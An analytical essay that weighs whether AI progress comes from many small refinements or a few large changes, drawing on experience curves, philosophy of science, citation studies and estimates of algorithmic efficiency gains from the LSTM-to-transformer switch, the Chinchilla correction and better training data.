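The model was meant to explain a pattern engineers had known for decades. In 1936 T. P. Wright published a study of aircraft production, and researchers have since plotted the costs of many products against the total number ever made. These plots, called experience curves, often follow a power law. In a typical case, cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. McNerney and colleagues show approximate power laws for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors.

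Their model gives the typical 20% when γd is 3, for example when each change affects three components and γ is 1. This agreement is suggestive, but γ is hard to measure on its own, so many designs could be made to fit the same curve. As a better test, they proposed mapping the connections in many technologies and checking whether the more entangled ones improved more slowly.

On a curve of this kind, the cost halves each time cumulative production grows eightfold. If a factory has made 1,000 units and continues to make 1,000 a year, the next halving takes 7 years and the one after that takes 56. If its cumulative production instead doubles every year, each halving takes 3 years for as long as that growth continues. The same applies to research if we count attempts instead of units. Steady compounding requires exponential growth in attempts, as steady discovery does in Rescher's formula.

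Production may not be what drives the improvement. McNerney and colleagues use it only as a stand-in for the number of attempts, and they list investment, research spending and time as alternatives. Some researchers have fitted the same kinds of data with a model in which costs fall exponentially with time. The two descriptions are almost impossible to tell apart while production grows exponentially. Once that growth stops, progress should continue at the old rate if time is the driver, but each halving of cost should take longer than the last if effort is.

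### Growth and outside inventions

The industrial evidence has another weakness as a guide to AI research. Enos's figures for improvement in the beta phase combine three things: larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries, and greater skill in running the equipment. Only the last clearly comes from people refining a process with what they already had. Larger plants make sense only while demand is growing, and borrowed advances come from other research areas.

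A defender of refinement can reply that AI has the same advantages. Training budgets have grown quickly, and better chips arrive from outside. These are good reasons to expect better results, but they don't show whether there are ideas left to find in transformer research itself. Software such as optimisation solvers and chess engines offers a closer comparison for that question than refineries do, provided the old and new programs run on the same machine.

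Refining also improved much more slowly. Between 1913 and 1955, refiners cut the raw material they needed per ton-mile about fourfold, while Amodei says the cost of AI training falls by that factor in a single year. Labour fell 140-fold over the same period, or about 12% a year. The history of refining supports the claim that small improvements can add up over decades, but it gives no reason to expect them to add up at 4× a year.

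## The view that progress waits for a new approach

People who hold the third view expect each approach to yield less over time and the area to continue because someone introduces another. Similarly, oil refiners eliminated the Burton process's regular shutdowns only by replacing the process. On this view, a slowdown is evidence about the current approach but little evidence about how much further researchers can take the problem.

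This view is compatible with a smooth long-run trend. Suppose each approach improves results tenfold over ten years and then stalls, and a successor is ready every time. After fifty years results are 100,000 times better, the same as with steady growth of 26% a year. A chart with one point per decade would look the same as one for fifty years of compounding refinements, unless a successor arrived late.

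### Normal science

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of this pattern in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). As *Chaining and the temporal dynamics of scientists' publishing behaviour* summarises it, science alternates between normal and revolutionary periods. In normal periods, scientists model their work on accepted examples of good research, called exemplars. Results that don't fit the shared framework, called anomalies, may build up until scientists adopt a new framework, or paradigm.

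Kuhn compared normal science to solving puzzles. A person who can't finish a jigsaw blames himself, and a researcher whose change to the transformer fails usually blames the change rather than the transformer. Kuhn still thought normal science was valuable, because people who trust a framework examine details that nobody would otherwise bother with, and their precise expectations help them notice when something is wrong. Refinement could therefore help end an approach by exposing its faults.

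Kuhn gave no rule for telling an anomaly from a puzzle that nobody has solved yet. If language models keep making a certain kind of mistake, one researcher may see a fundamental flaw while another expects next year's training data to fix it.

### A test for a failing programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to supply such a rule in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. In his terms, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members don't give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For language models, the core might be that training a large network to predict text produces general ability. The network's design and the choice of data would belong to the belt.

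Every programme adjusts its belt, so Lakatos looked at what the adjustments achieve. His test has three steps:

1. Identify what the researchers changed in response to a problem.
2. Ask whether the change predicts any new fact, beyond the problem it was meant to fix.
3. Check whether any of those predictions came true.

A programme is progressive if its changes keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating if the changes only patch failures after they occur. Astronomy has an example of each kind of change. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. They could explain Mercury's orbit only after Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

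The test also works on AI research, up to a point. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, which is a successful prediction of a new fact. A change to the transformer that helps only in its inventors' own code is closer to a patch, and comparisons by Narang, Zhao and their colleagues suggest that many published changes are like that.

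However, a programme can pass the test, and so be progressive in Lakatos's sense, even as its returns diminish. A scaling law predicts that each further gain will require more resources than the last, and each time that prediction comes true, it counts as another success for the programme.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, raised a different problem in the same 1970 volume. A programme that looks degenerate today may be at the start of a long recovery, so the test can justify quitting only if it comes with a time limit. But any limit is arbitrary, because if it was reasonable to wait ten years, there is no clear reason not to wait eleven.

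The history of neural networks supports Feyerabend's view. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, recount that before 2012 most machine-learning researchers had little interest in deep networks, which they thought needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. Then AlexNet, a deep network trained on graphics chips, became the first program with an error rate below 25% on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition. A funder who had applied a strict time limit in 2005 would have cut off the approach that now dominates the field.

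Lakatos answered in 1971 that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it is doing. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Journals and funders may still refuse to support the programme. Feyerabend objected that a standard that lets a scientist do anything isn't much of a standard. His objection is fair for individual scientists, but a funder has to divide a budget whether or not philosophers can say when to abandon a programme, and an honest comparison of what rival programmes have predicted is better than a comparison of their reputations. The comparison can justify giving the weaker programme less money even if it doesn't show that there is nothing left to find in it.

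### Successive S-curves

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea to industry. He argued that engineers work within a technological paradigm, a shared view of which problems to work on and what kind of solution to look for, and that their ordinary improvements follow a trajectory within it. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, turned a similar idea into advice for managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He held that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off towards a ceiling. He warned that a company that keeps refining the old technology near its ceiling will lose to one that has already started on the next.

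Foster plotted performance against effort instead of time, so a curve doesn't flatten just because people have stopped working on the technology. A common formula for the curve is

$$P(x) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(x - x_0)}}$$

where P is performance, x the effort spent so far, K the ceiling, r how sharply the curve rises, and x₀ the point at which performance reaches half the ceiling. The table compares an old approach with a ceiling of 100 and a new one with a ceiling of 300. The new approach reaches its halfway point ten units of effort later, and r is 0.5 for both.

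| Effort spent on each | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 15 | 92 | 23 |
| 18 | 98 | 81 |
| 19 | 99 | 113 |
| 25 | 100 | 277 |

At 15 units the new approach is only a quarter as good as the old one, so a fair comparison would favour the old. By 19 units the new approach is ahead. Researchers who drop every idea that loses to the baseline would have dropped this one. But they would have been right to drop most ideas with the same early results, because methods that never become good start out looking much the same.

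Clayton Christensen tested the S-curve on the disk drive industry in two 1992 papers. In the first, on components, he found that firms using the same technology saw it level off at different points. IBM switched early from ferrite heads, the parts that read and write data on the disk, to newer thin-film heads. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept working on ferrite heads and reached much higher storage densities with them than IBM had. Christensen pointed out that a forecast that a technology is mature may cause the plateau it predicts, at least within one firm, because engineers who believe the forecast stop trying to improve the technology.

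Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) qualified Foster's advice to attack. New firms had an advantage when an innovation changed how a disk drive's components fitted together, but not when it changed the components themselves, so a new approach doesn't always come from outsiders.

In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis published a broader test covering fourteen technologies in four markets, including lighting, printers and computer memory. Most of the technologies went through long periods with no improvement, broken by sudden large gains, rather than following a single S-curve. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once. Gas-discharge lighting, for instance, stagnated and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which was improving every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially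 and took the lead back.

A manager who had read the first plateau as a ceiling would have given up on the technology too early. These histories show that a plateau is poor evidence that an approach has reached its limit, though every approach may still have one. McNerney and colleagues' model of interacting components can produce similar steps without any ceiling.

### Sutskever and LeCun on language models

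Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of a version of this view in AI. In a talk in December 2024, he said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, would end in its current form. Computing power was growing, while models had "but one internet" to learn from. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers", and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do.

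Some listeners took this as a forecast of a plateau. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He had told Patel that he thought this was the ability to generalise. Models do this far worse than people, he said, so they need many more examples and can do well on hard tests yet fail at simple work. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

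Models have continued to improve since then, as he said they would. The rest of his claim can't be tested yet, because there is no agreed measure of the missing ability and his 5 to 20 years have barely begun. His 2024 forecast is also hard to score, because it depends on what counts as a new approach. Much of the recent progress has come from training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is a large change from learning only to predict text. That change could be called a new approach, which would support Sutskever's forecast, or a refinement, since the models are still transformers and still start with pre-training.

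Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for images and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has made bolder predictions. In February 2023 he called large language models "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. One of his arguments that year was mathematical. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

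$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for one of 1,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model can't recover from an error. Developers have since trained models to check and correct their own work. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their language models had written long proofs good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such proofs would be very unlikely if errors accumulated according to the formula.

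An earlier prediction by LeCun also proved wrong. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Later language models, when asked, correctly answered that the object would move.

The deadline for LeCun's most testable forecast hasn't passed. In January 2025 he predicted that the current approach would last three to five years, and said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models as the central component of an AI system. In October 2026, they were still the central component of the leading systems. LeCun has since founded a company to build his alternative, world models, which learn, largely from video, to predict how a situation will change. By Lakatos's test, his failed predictions count against his reasons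 for thinking that language models are a dead end. They don't show that language models will reach human-level intelligence, or that world models won't reach it first.

### How success narrows the search

An area that depends on new approaches needs people working on them before the old one stalls. Several studies suggest that a successful approach draws those people away.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. They suggested two reasons why a large volume of new papers might keep old ideas dominant: overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, and new ideas arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to build a following.

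The citation data fitted this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans also measured the share of new papers that were disruptive, meaning that later work tended to cite them without citing the older papers they built on. The predicted share was 49% in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 13% in one with 100,000.

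Size may not be the cause, though. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe another possibility, that a young field explores until it finds a fruitful approach, which then lets the field grow. They found an effect of size beyond that of time but could not rule out this explanation. A field can also progress rapidly while its list of famous papers stays stable. The most-cited article in molecular biology appeared in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet they concede that the field is hardly stagnant.

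Bao and Li studied what happens to individual researchers when a new approach does arrive. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, in the decade before deep learning took off in 2013. For each year, they measured how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how the new papers ranked by citations among papers from the same conference and year.

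Before 2013, the similarity between a researcher's new and earlier work had no clear relation to citation rank. Afterwards, researchers whose new work was 10 points more similar to their earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower. Yet researchers who stuck to their topics published slightly more papers, and those who had published the most were the least likely to change direction. Habits that had worked well under the old approach slowed their move to the new one. Researchers who partly changed direction, keeping a 25–50% overlap with their earlier work, gained the most in rank.

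The effect is small, and the regression explained only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. It covered just 2,739 of the researchers, because measuring similarity requires papers from more than one year. The study did not track people who left for other conferences. Fashionable work also attracts more citations, as Bao and Li acknowledge, so a lower rank after 2013 need not mean worse work.

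Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, make a much larger claim, that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would come. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed flat until 2017, the year of the transformer, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. When researchers moved between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% of the moves ended in AI.

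These figures show that attention shifted towards AI, but they are weaker evidence of a shift towards a single approach, because the AI category includes fuzzy logic, QR codes and educational robotics as well as neural networks.

Lu and colleagues counted each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. They classed a noun as stable if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that threshold. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, but each increase was followed by a decline. The total number in use fell slightly below its fitted ceiling after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer.

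Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention", "transformer" and "agent" were old words when AI researchers gave them new meanings, so the method would miss some of the most important ideas of the period. The fitted curve also includes a decline at the end of every cycle, so it can measure how steep a decline is but can't test whether one was bound to happen. The results for the most recent years are especially doubtful, because a noun counts as stable in 2024 only if it appears often enough in 2025, and the data come from a December 2025 snapshot that probably lacked some of that year's papers. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models.

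A ceiling on the number of nouns in use does not show that AI has reached a technical ceiling, because none of these studies measured how well any system performed or how much compute it needed. Researchers' attention narrowed after 2017 while AI systems improved rapidly. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on one approach can be efficient, but they worry about what will be left to build on when it stops working.

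Their own comparison with structural biology gives some reason to think the loss is reversible. They found a similar rise and fall in new ideas there after cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, became widespread. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, then brought a second, smaller rise, but the number of ideas in use grew much more than the number of new ones. They think AlphaFold probably revived lines of research that had nearly died out, by solving structures that the microscopes could not.

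## How much of AI's progress came from a few large changes

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. This gain could have come from dozens of refinements or from one or two major ideas. Researchers who keep refining the transformer can expect more such gains if refinements produced this one, but they may have to wait for the next major idea if they did not.

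### Where the 22,000× comes from

The simplest way to measure such a gain is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%.

Ho and colleagues instead fitted one statistical model to results from about 230 language models, all tested on the same few collections of text. They started from a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of training text separately:

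$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of text, and the other letters constants. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of text count for more, by a fixed percentage every year, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the results. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the two rates together give the yearly gain in compute. In their preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

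The 22,000× figure comes from extending this trend over about nine years. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and no model in their data matched an older one while using even 10,000 times less compute. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

They estimated a gain of 7.2× from the transformer alone, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2× is only about 20% of 22,000×, which would leave four-fifths of the progress to everything else. This is weaker evidence for compounding refinements than it looks. Their model assumed that the transformer cut the loss by the same proportion at every size, so it had little chance of detecting an advantage that grows with compute.

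*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raised a more general problem. Laboratories decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms use more text, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' gains to the text and underestimates progress. In the paper's simulations, true progress of 45% a year then came out as 16.5%. If better algorithms lead laboratories to use less text, the fit overestimates progress, and the same 45% came out as 93%.

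One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. The yearly rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Because the rate is in an exponent, applying the correction to the whole estimate would replace 22,000× with its ninth root, about 3×.

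Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data, but one of them later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay for Epoch AI. Whitfill suggested running experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

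### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, starting with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, which is tiny by current standards.

The largest efficiency gain, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer's main operation to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A newer way of tracking word order improved efficiency by 1.44×, and a newer activation function by 1.17×. Different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) changed efficiency by less than 5%.

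They then reverted four of these components at once, which produced a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 design. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but they measured only 1.33×. This shortfall accounts for nearly all of the difference between the 21.7× gain they expected from all the changes since the LSTM combined and the 7.9× they measured. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language before the transformer, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Switching from it to the retro transformer improved efficiency about 6× at this size, so most of the 7.9× came from one change.

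The 1.33× estimate is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×. Either way, the refinements added much less than the new architecture did.

### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9× total is far below 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues added generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, the design that DeepSeek V3 uses. This raised the total to only about 76×. They suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger models.

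To look for such scale-dependent improvements, they trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They fitted a power law with a floor of 1.9 to the best results of each design. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the retro transformer increased the exponent by about a third, while the refinements since 2017 barely changed it.

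Because the transformer has a larger exponent, its lead over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute slightly more than doubles this lead, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at about 77× for 2017 training budgets. The lead was therefore ten times as large at those budgets as in the small ablations, and it continued to grow after 2017 as budgets increased.

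Their other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, and only a little on more text. These are called the Kaplan rules, after the paper's first author. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 recommended increasing both about equally. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by calculation:

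1. Take a compute budget and divide it between parameters and text according to the Kaplan rules.
2. Use the Chinchilla scaling law to predict the loss of that model.
3. Calculate how much compute a model with the Chinchilla division would need to reach the same loss.
4. Divide the original budget by that amount.

Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues had calculated 2× to 4× for the largest models. These figures apply only if developers followed the Kaplan rules before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

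### The sum for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute budget in 2023. Because the gains multiply, calculating each one's share of the total requires logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the Kaplan rules | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan rules to Chinchilla rules | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
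| All other changes in the sum | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer alone accounts for most of the total, and together with the Chinchilla correction it makes up 88%. The Chinchilla correction's gain of 3.7× is about what seven independent refinements of 1.2× would give. The remaining 2.6× is largely a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which comes from other papers.

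The total of 3,360× falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain that gap, as could many small changes that the experiments left out. A steady flow of unpublished gains, such as the compute multipliers Amodei describes, would not appear in the table.

Quite different totals can be found elsewhere, because earlier versions of the paper gave other numbers and extended the calculation to larger budgets. The Epoch AI essay quotes a total of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. This is close to Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, but the two calculations cover different years and budgets, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

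### Progress with no new ideas

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year and changes only the amount of compute, which it increases by a factor of 4.1 each time, the usual growth rate for notable models.

The company's algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, which would need more and more extra compute to keep up with these models. Yearly progress is zero when measured against a dense transformer (one without separate experts), because it would always need about twice as much compute, assuming that the gain from experts is the same at every size. Both measurements are correct, although nobody invented anything new during this time.

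A chart of steady algorithmic progress is therefore weak evidence that researchers are producing new ideas at a steady rate. Part of the trend that Ho and colleagues measured could come from a single 2017 idea becoming more valuable over time. Testing whether researchers are still making discoveries requires comparing new methods with recent ones at the same compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much of the gain in efficiency depended on growing compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to the transformer.

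*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with a simple formula:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A any further achieves nothing. In such a world, researchers with fixed compute would seem to have run out of ideas, although the same ideas would start to pay off again as soon as someone gave them more compute.

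### How firm the result is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in calling the evidence that past progress favoured large scales conclusive. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend a fitted line across roughly five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error at the end. The size of the total is much less certain than how it divides up. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Under every variation they tried, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the total.

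The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate the same way for both designs, and they dropped one standard LSTM setting when the model did better without it. But many researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers, while there was very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might give the LSTM a larger exponent and so reduce the 352×. The 352× could also be too low, because the models read passages of only 128 tokens and transformers may have a greater advantage on long texts, as Ho and colleagues point out.

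The treatment of mixture of experts is doubtful too. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain from mixture of experts over a dense transformer grows with compute, one reporting 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If 7× replaced the 2× in the sum, the total would rise to about 11,800× and mixture of experts would account for a fifth of it. That would strengthen the case that a few changes produced most of the progress, and it would also mean there had been some progress over a dense transformer.

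Observations of released models cannot yet show how much of AI's progress came from a few large changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, could not analyse scale dependence because its starting models did not cover a wide enough range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on training models by trial and error, and it included no experiments on training data.

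### How much came from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar architectures, which is one reason to credit better data for the progress between them. They appeared almost six years apart, so the Epoch AI essay's guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year implies a nearly millionfold difference. The essay argues that changes in architecture probably can't explain a gap that large. Scale dependence may explain part of it, but capabilities also improved in a year when training compute hardly grew, which the essay suggests fits better data more closely.

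He thinks the best argument for data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who holds that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is due to better data. Millidge says the open models Llama 2 and Qwen3 have almost identical architectures and training methods, but Qwen3 is far better because its developers used more text and chose it to suit the tasks they cared about. Companies also pay experts large sums to write questions and worked answers. Surge AI, which sells such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

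Millidge argued from experience and offered no measurements. If developers choose data to match the benchmarks, part of the gain may also appear only on those benchmarks, much as Toolformer's calculator helped only with some tasks. Some of the apparent efficiency also depends on which compute is counted. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

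Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on both old and new data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han reported such an experiment in September 2026. For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained program had filtered for quality. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss depends on the text.

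At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data brought a gain of 12.0× and newer recipes a gain of 3.7×, so data mattered more than recipes after GPT-2. This is consistent with the large share that Gundlach and colleagues give to the transformer, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But that independence need not apply to compute. They measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is again much smaller than the roughly 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7×.

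They list several reasons for caution. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and they extrapolated some of the gains. Most of the benchmark questions are multiple choice in ordinary English, which puts collections rich in code or scientific papers at a disadvantage. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought mentions a paper that found that filtering helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones.

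Their most important caveat about the recipes is that the 3.7× leaves out how changes to the model made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures and saving memory. They think this is the main reason those changes mattered. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that some of the changes they tested save little compute but make training more stable.

One reason to doubt the conclusion that refinements contributed only 12% is that the transformer's 352× gain is available only to someone who can train one with 10²² FLOP. If learning to train at that scale took years of small fixes, then part of the gain credited to the transformer depended on refinements. An ablation on a tiny model can't detect this dependence, because the tiny model would have trained successfully without those fixes.

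### What released models show

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study treats the effect of release period as progress shared by all developers, and attributes the variation that the three factors don't explain to individual models.

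For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30% after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, scored 85%. Between the two models, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress was worth 7.5×. The estimates place all of that shared progress between the first and second of the three periods, but they are too imprecise to establish that it then stopped.

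Refinement mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute in the smallest model that scored at least 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the fall. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues think this may leave considerable room for better design, though some of the difference comes from models specialised for other tasks.

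The estimate of compute's share of progress has some weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute used for several secret models, though compute still dominated when they left those models out. They also excluded models trained to reason at length, which brought some of the largest recent gains. Their method assumed that compute had the same effect in every period, so it would credit compute with much of the benefit of an algorithm that works better at scale. They found no significant change in compute's effect over time, but nearly all the models they tested were transformers, so the switch to transformers, the largest known change of this kind, had already happened.

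This study therefore separates the effect of ideas from the effect of compute better than it separates large ideas from small ones. Its 7.5× figure could come from one widely copied change or from thirty minor ones.

### Whether data work counts as refinement

The balance between large and small changes depends on whether data work counts as many refinements or as one large change. As a rough illustration, combining Patel and Han's 12× with Gundlach and colleagues' sum gives a total of about 40,000×, although the two figures come from different years, budgets and measures. If data work counts as many refinements, the share of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction falls from 88% to 68%, and refinements make up the rest. If it counts as one large change, three large changes account for 91%.

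The improvement in training data looks more like refinement than a single breakthrough. Patel and Han found that efficiency generally rose from one year's collection to the next, by an average of about 1.5× a year, though one collection did worse than its predecessor. The practical work also consists of separate steps, such as extracting text from web pages more cleanly, removing duplicates, training better filters and adjusting the mixture of sources. Each step improves an existing collection without replacing the approach. There is still a case for treating the improvement as one change, because developers went from collecting whatever text they could find to choosing text, and later writing it, for the abilities they wanted, which alters what later work builds on.

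Most data work therefore fits the definition of refinement better. If it is counted that way, one major idea still produced more of the progress since 2012 than everything else combined, but refinements produced most of the measurable gains in efficiency since 2019. That may not continue indefinitely, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, and better selection can extract only so much from a fixed supply of text.

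## Whether reported small gains are real and add up

Patel and Han trained the same models on every collection of web text they compared, so they could show that the collections had improved from year to year. Most papers offer weaker evidence because the team that invents a method also chooses the baseline, runs both and reports the difference. Researchers in several fields published such reports for years with hardly any overall progress. Yet contributors to one public contest have made about eighty improvements, each added to the ones before it.

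### How papers can improve while a field stands still

Suppose a search engine from 2000 scores 40 on a standard test. Over the next ten years, ten teams each add one idea to the 2000 system and raise its score to 42. All ten truthfully report a gain of 5%. Someone who assumes each team built on the previous one's system would expect a score of 40 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 65. But no team started from another team's system, so the best score is still 42. Combining all ten ideas in one system might raise the score to about 65, or leave it near 42 if they all fix the same weakness.

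The baseline may also have been weak. If a rival system already scored 44 in 2000, none of the ten papers describes a system as good as that rival. Their ideas could still be useful if they also improved the rival. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tested this for search in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* and found that a significant improvement over a weak system was a poor guide to whether the same technique would improve a strong one. Some techniques made the strong systems worse.

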